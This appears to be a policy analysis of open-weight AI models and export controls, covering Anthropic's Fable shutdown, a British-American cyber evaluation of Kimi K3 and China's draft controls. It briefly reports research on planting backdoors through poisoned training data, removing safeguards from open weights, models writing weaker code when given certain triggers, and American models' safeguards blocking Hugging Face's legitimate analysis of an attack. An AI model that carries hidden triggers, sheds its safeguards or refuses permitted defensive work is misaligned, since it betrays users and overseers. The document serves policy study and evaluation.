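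The executive order of 2 June was supposed to provide such a process. According to Compliance Week, it proposed giving federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release and did not authorise mandatory licensing. After the Anthropic letter, HSF Kramer asked how voluntary this review was. The government's power to shut down a model gives its developer a strong reason to cooperate. But Anthropic had cooperated before releasing Fable, and officials still ordered it to cut off foreign users three days after the launch. If developers conclude that cooperation offers no protection, they may share less about their models' weaknesses.

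The White House accord of September is also voluntary. Lutnick based his decision to withdraw the controls on the risks that the two models "now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the department can still send another letter if it judges a future model more dangerous.

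## Do restrictions on open-weight models serve safety or competition?

The restrictions on open-weight models that American officials have considered mostly serve competition, because they apply to Chinese models regardless of how dangerous those models are. Open weights do raise a safety problem, since nobody can recall a published model. A rule aimed at that problem would require developers from any country to test a model before publishing it, but the federal government has no such rule.

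The debate is confusing partly because people use "restricting open models" for four different measures.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping publication of American weights | American developers | No such rule; the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights |
| Limiting American use of Chinese models | American companies and agencies | No general limit; officials have discussed compulsory disclosure |
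| Punishing distillation | Chinese developers accused of copying | Sanctions threatened in July, but no action reported by November |
| Limiting exports of Chinese models | Chinese developers | Registration required since October; licensing proposed |

### Why American rules left open weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open weights from the AI Diffusion Rule's control on models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the exemption, quotes the official reasoning that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". This was a judgement about the models of early 2025, and officials could have revised it as models improved. Instead, BIS rescinded the control on closed weights.

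There was also the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's spread after publication, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out. An export licence normally authorises a transfer to a known recipient, whereas a published model goes to everyone at once. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for the whole world, which was odd from a safety point of view.

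### The safety case against publishing weights

When Fable 5's safeguards failed in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off and bring it back with better safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do that, because other people already have copies.

People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite research from May 2026 showing that this is quick and easy. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already warned that adapting models was getting cheaper and that nobody monitors how people use open models. Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using a model on Anthropic's own computers. If they had run an open-weight model privately, no developer would have seen what they were doing.

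The delay before such abilities become freely available is getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy paper from the conservative Manhattan Institute.

The evidence on biological weapons concerns biological AI tools, many of which are small specialised models that a rule for the largest language models would miss. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the report of the same name, says that 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

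### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The most detailed public evidence on a recent open-weight model comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on a joint British and American test, published on 23 July and updated in August. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

The evaluation used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In the other test, "The Last Ones", the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

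| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did better than the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the network attack.

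Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also let it help develop exploits, so an attacker may not need to remove the safeguards.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left one route open. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent.

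A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. At 10 percent per attempt, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Against a real company, however, each failure might alert the defenders.

The comparison also understates how much Kimi K3 could help an attacker. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could use its full ability, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger American model.

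The evaluators published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, when it could still have withheld them. Neither government could force it to wait. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

Testing of Chinese models has been patchy. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first of them to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI. He recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

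For now, Chinese open-weight models don't seem able to do much damage, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. If they stay four to seven months behind, they should match the American models in this comparison around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models can help defenders investigate attacks, though a model that will discuss attacks also helps people plan them. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted to use AI to analyse the break-in, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers.

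Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and on the American government, because no government can withdraw a model that a hospital or a cybersecurity agency has already downloaded. At the G7 summit in June, days after the Anthropic order, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, as quoted in National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

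An August 2026 industry letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) makes the broader economic argument that open weights increase competition and give Americans more control over their technology. It compares open models to open-source software, which gave American engineers a common foundation to build on. Because any company with servers can offer an open model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Companies that sell computing benefit from this, which is a reason for some caution about their advice, but prices do fall.

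Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings without its developer's permission, and they can repeat each other's tests on exactly the same version. But they can't tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on. Anthropic and UK AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Inspectors can't reliably rule out such backdoors.

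The best-known American critic of open weights is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, which sells closed models. He calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in new frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Ball's objection is about progress, so if he is right, people who want AI development to slow down might see the reduced investment as an advantage.

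An American ban on publishing weights could also fail to make anyone safer. Another Just Security article argues that a ban would not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work, which Beijing may soon limit.

Some writers want neither a ban nor a complete exemption. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A proposal published in Just Security would decide how to release each model based on its dangers instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. These proposals come closest to safety-oriented governance because they would treat American and Chinese models with the same abilities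 alike. They would also make the decision before publication, when it can still make a difference.

### How much do American companies use Chinese models?

Chinese models are common in American products, but nobody seems to have measured how common. According to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Composer 2, a model from the programming tool Cursor, is built on a version of Kimi. The report attributes the Chinese models' popularity to low prices and good enough performance. Airbnb told Reuters that most of its AI use involves American models and that it runs the Chinese ones only through American service providers.

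On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to more than 45 percent in April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute. National Law Review puts the share at about 61 percent by mid-2026. On Hugging Face, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5 percent.

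These figures include users outside the United States. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that downloads a model once may use it a million times or never. The statistics show that Chinese models are the main choice for developers who want open weights, but not what share of American AI use involves Chinese models.

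### Disclosure, government purchases and sanctions

In the summer of 2026, some officials hinted that they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Technology companies campaigned against this, and no restrictions followed. By November, the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times reports that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing, and that it was unclear whether the plan had much support.

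Disclosure would tell customers where a model comes from but not whether it is safe. But there are security reasons to care about origin. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Neither result shows that anyone planted the behaviour. The Manhattan Institute, which reports both, knows of no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

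Even so, a model's country of origin is a crude measure of its risk. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone does not make a model easy to hijack. If officials wanted to protect customers from unsafe AI, they could make companies disclose test results for every model they use, including American ones.

The case for limiting government purchases is stronger, because agencies hold sensitive data and the Booz Allen result specifically concerns government users. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. A purchasing ban protects the government's own systems but doesn't stop criminals from downloading the same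 models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese AI companies that steal intellectual property by distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused China in April of doing so on an "industrial scale", and he later claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Semafor notes that some experts doubt this. The dates partly support their doubts, because the June shutdown meant the public could use Fable for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but it seems unlikely to have built most of the model from them.

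Distillation can harm safety by spreading a model's abilities without its safeguards. It may also spread some abilities less than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking. If the original model refuses to write attacks, for example, its answers will contain few attacks for a new model to learn from.

Sanctions for distillation would still be a poor safety measure, because they would punish copying regardless of how dangerous the resulting model was. A Chinese company that developed an equally dangerous model on its own and published it without safeguards would face no penalty.

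### The Manhattan Institute's proposed exchange

American AI companies want Congress to grant them a limited antitrust exemption so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers who choose Chinese models because new versions keep coming could then plan around American ones instead.

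The exemption could help safety if it let companies coordinate on more than distillation. Amodei has said that legal difficulties hinder some coordination on the pace of development. The independent evaluation is also a real safety condition. But the main aim is to win users from Chinese models, which could conflict with the evaluation. The paper accepts that each model would have to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and not threaten the developer's intellectual property, and that few models may meet all these conditions.

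If a Chinese company published a model that could break into well-defended networks, an American model would have to match it to compete, and would then probably fail any serious safety evaluation. The American developer could argue that publishing its model adds little danger because the Chinese one is already available. If evaluators accepted that argument, the least careful developer would in effect set the safety standard for everyone.

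### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft, Announcement 48, would ban exports of 14 of them and require licences for the other 26 (ChinaTalk, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the Associated Press as reporting that 23 of the 40 concern AI.

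A large model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation, for instance of overall performance, amount of use or training efficiency

The first condition has no immediate effect. The largest Chinese training runs have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, partly because China is short of chips. The second condition matters much more, since ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects other developers to pass that size with their next releases. Chinese developers, including Tencent, often use the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computing power a model needs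 but not its number of parameters. A company could avoid the second condition by publishing a slightly smaller model, though that model might still reach a top ten.

The ministries would not restrict weights that are already public. According to Shivam, use through websites, apps and other hosted services would also remain unrestricted. The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of hosted models. The commerce ministry also promised to clear open-source technology immediately once a developer has filed the paperwork, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

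One part took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, companies must register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or pass control of them to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other transactions to this requirement. Its form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights online.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since settled the final text. In the meantime, developers have a reason to publish large models quickly, because weights that are already public will stay exempt. The rule could therefore increase the number of powerful models released online in the short term, even if it eventually restricts them.

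### Safety, leverage or retaliation?

Parts of the draft look like safety rules. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's 2023 executive order and California's safety law, and it covers technology for cyberattacks and AI agents in sensitive places such as defence systems. But the third condition counts a top-ten ranking for safety as a reason to require a licence, which is unlikely in a rule meant to keep dangerous models from spreading. ChinaTalk concludes that the controls on large models mainly protect intellectual property, which Xi Jinping has described as a matter of national security.

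Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is using the draft as leverage, to show that it could cut off the supply, rather than to cut it off. In recent years, China has used the same list to control technology for rare earths and batteries, on which other countries depend. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares free Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications strategy, which makes customers dependent on everything sold around the product. But published weights give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do. A factory needs new magnets every month, while a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, so Beijing can threaten to withhold only future models.

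Retaliation fits the timing less well. The draft appeared a month before the Remote Access Rule, so it cannot have been a response to it. Chinese officials were reportedly already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. American officials were threatening Chinese developers at the time, which may have had some influence. But the podcast describes Beijing as balancing the competitiveness of its models against security and control, and those concerns would exist without any American threat.

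Whatever its purpose, the draft could improve safety if it delays the publication of very capable models. It would also mean fewer powerful Chinese models in American products, which is part of what American officials want. Jin and colleagues' research suggests that American restrictions helped make open weights attractive to Chinese developers in the first place.

### Where export law can still act

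Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints". The clearest opportunity to intervene is before publication, while the developer still has the only copy, but only Beijing can do so for Chinese models.

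After a company publishes a model's weights, a government can still restrict the chips that people need to run it, but this would not stop a small group of attackers. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. That many chips are easy to rent, and the number is far below the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 758. Chip controls can still limit how many people a company serves with an open model, or how quickly it trains the next one.

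A licence requirement for publishing weights would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled that export restrictions on computer source code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court later withdrew the opinion, but according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024), a Cornell law professor told the Commerce Department that other courts had relied on its reasoning and that AI companies might use it to challenge controls on weights. The export regulations already exempt widely disseminated software, an exemption that Harvard Law Review connects to the same constitutional values.

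Weights may get less First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, while nobody can read a model's weights directly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. American courts generally expect licensing systems that restrict speech to provide clear criteria, fast decisions and prompt review by a judge, none of which the secret letter to Anthropic offered.

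The Supreme Court upheld a law against the Chinese-owned app TikTok in January 2025, mainly because the app collected data on millions of Americans. That reason would be hard to apply to a ban on Americans downloading Chinese open-weight models, because a model running on an American company's own servers does not have to send any data to China.
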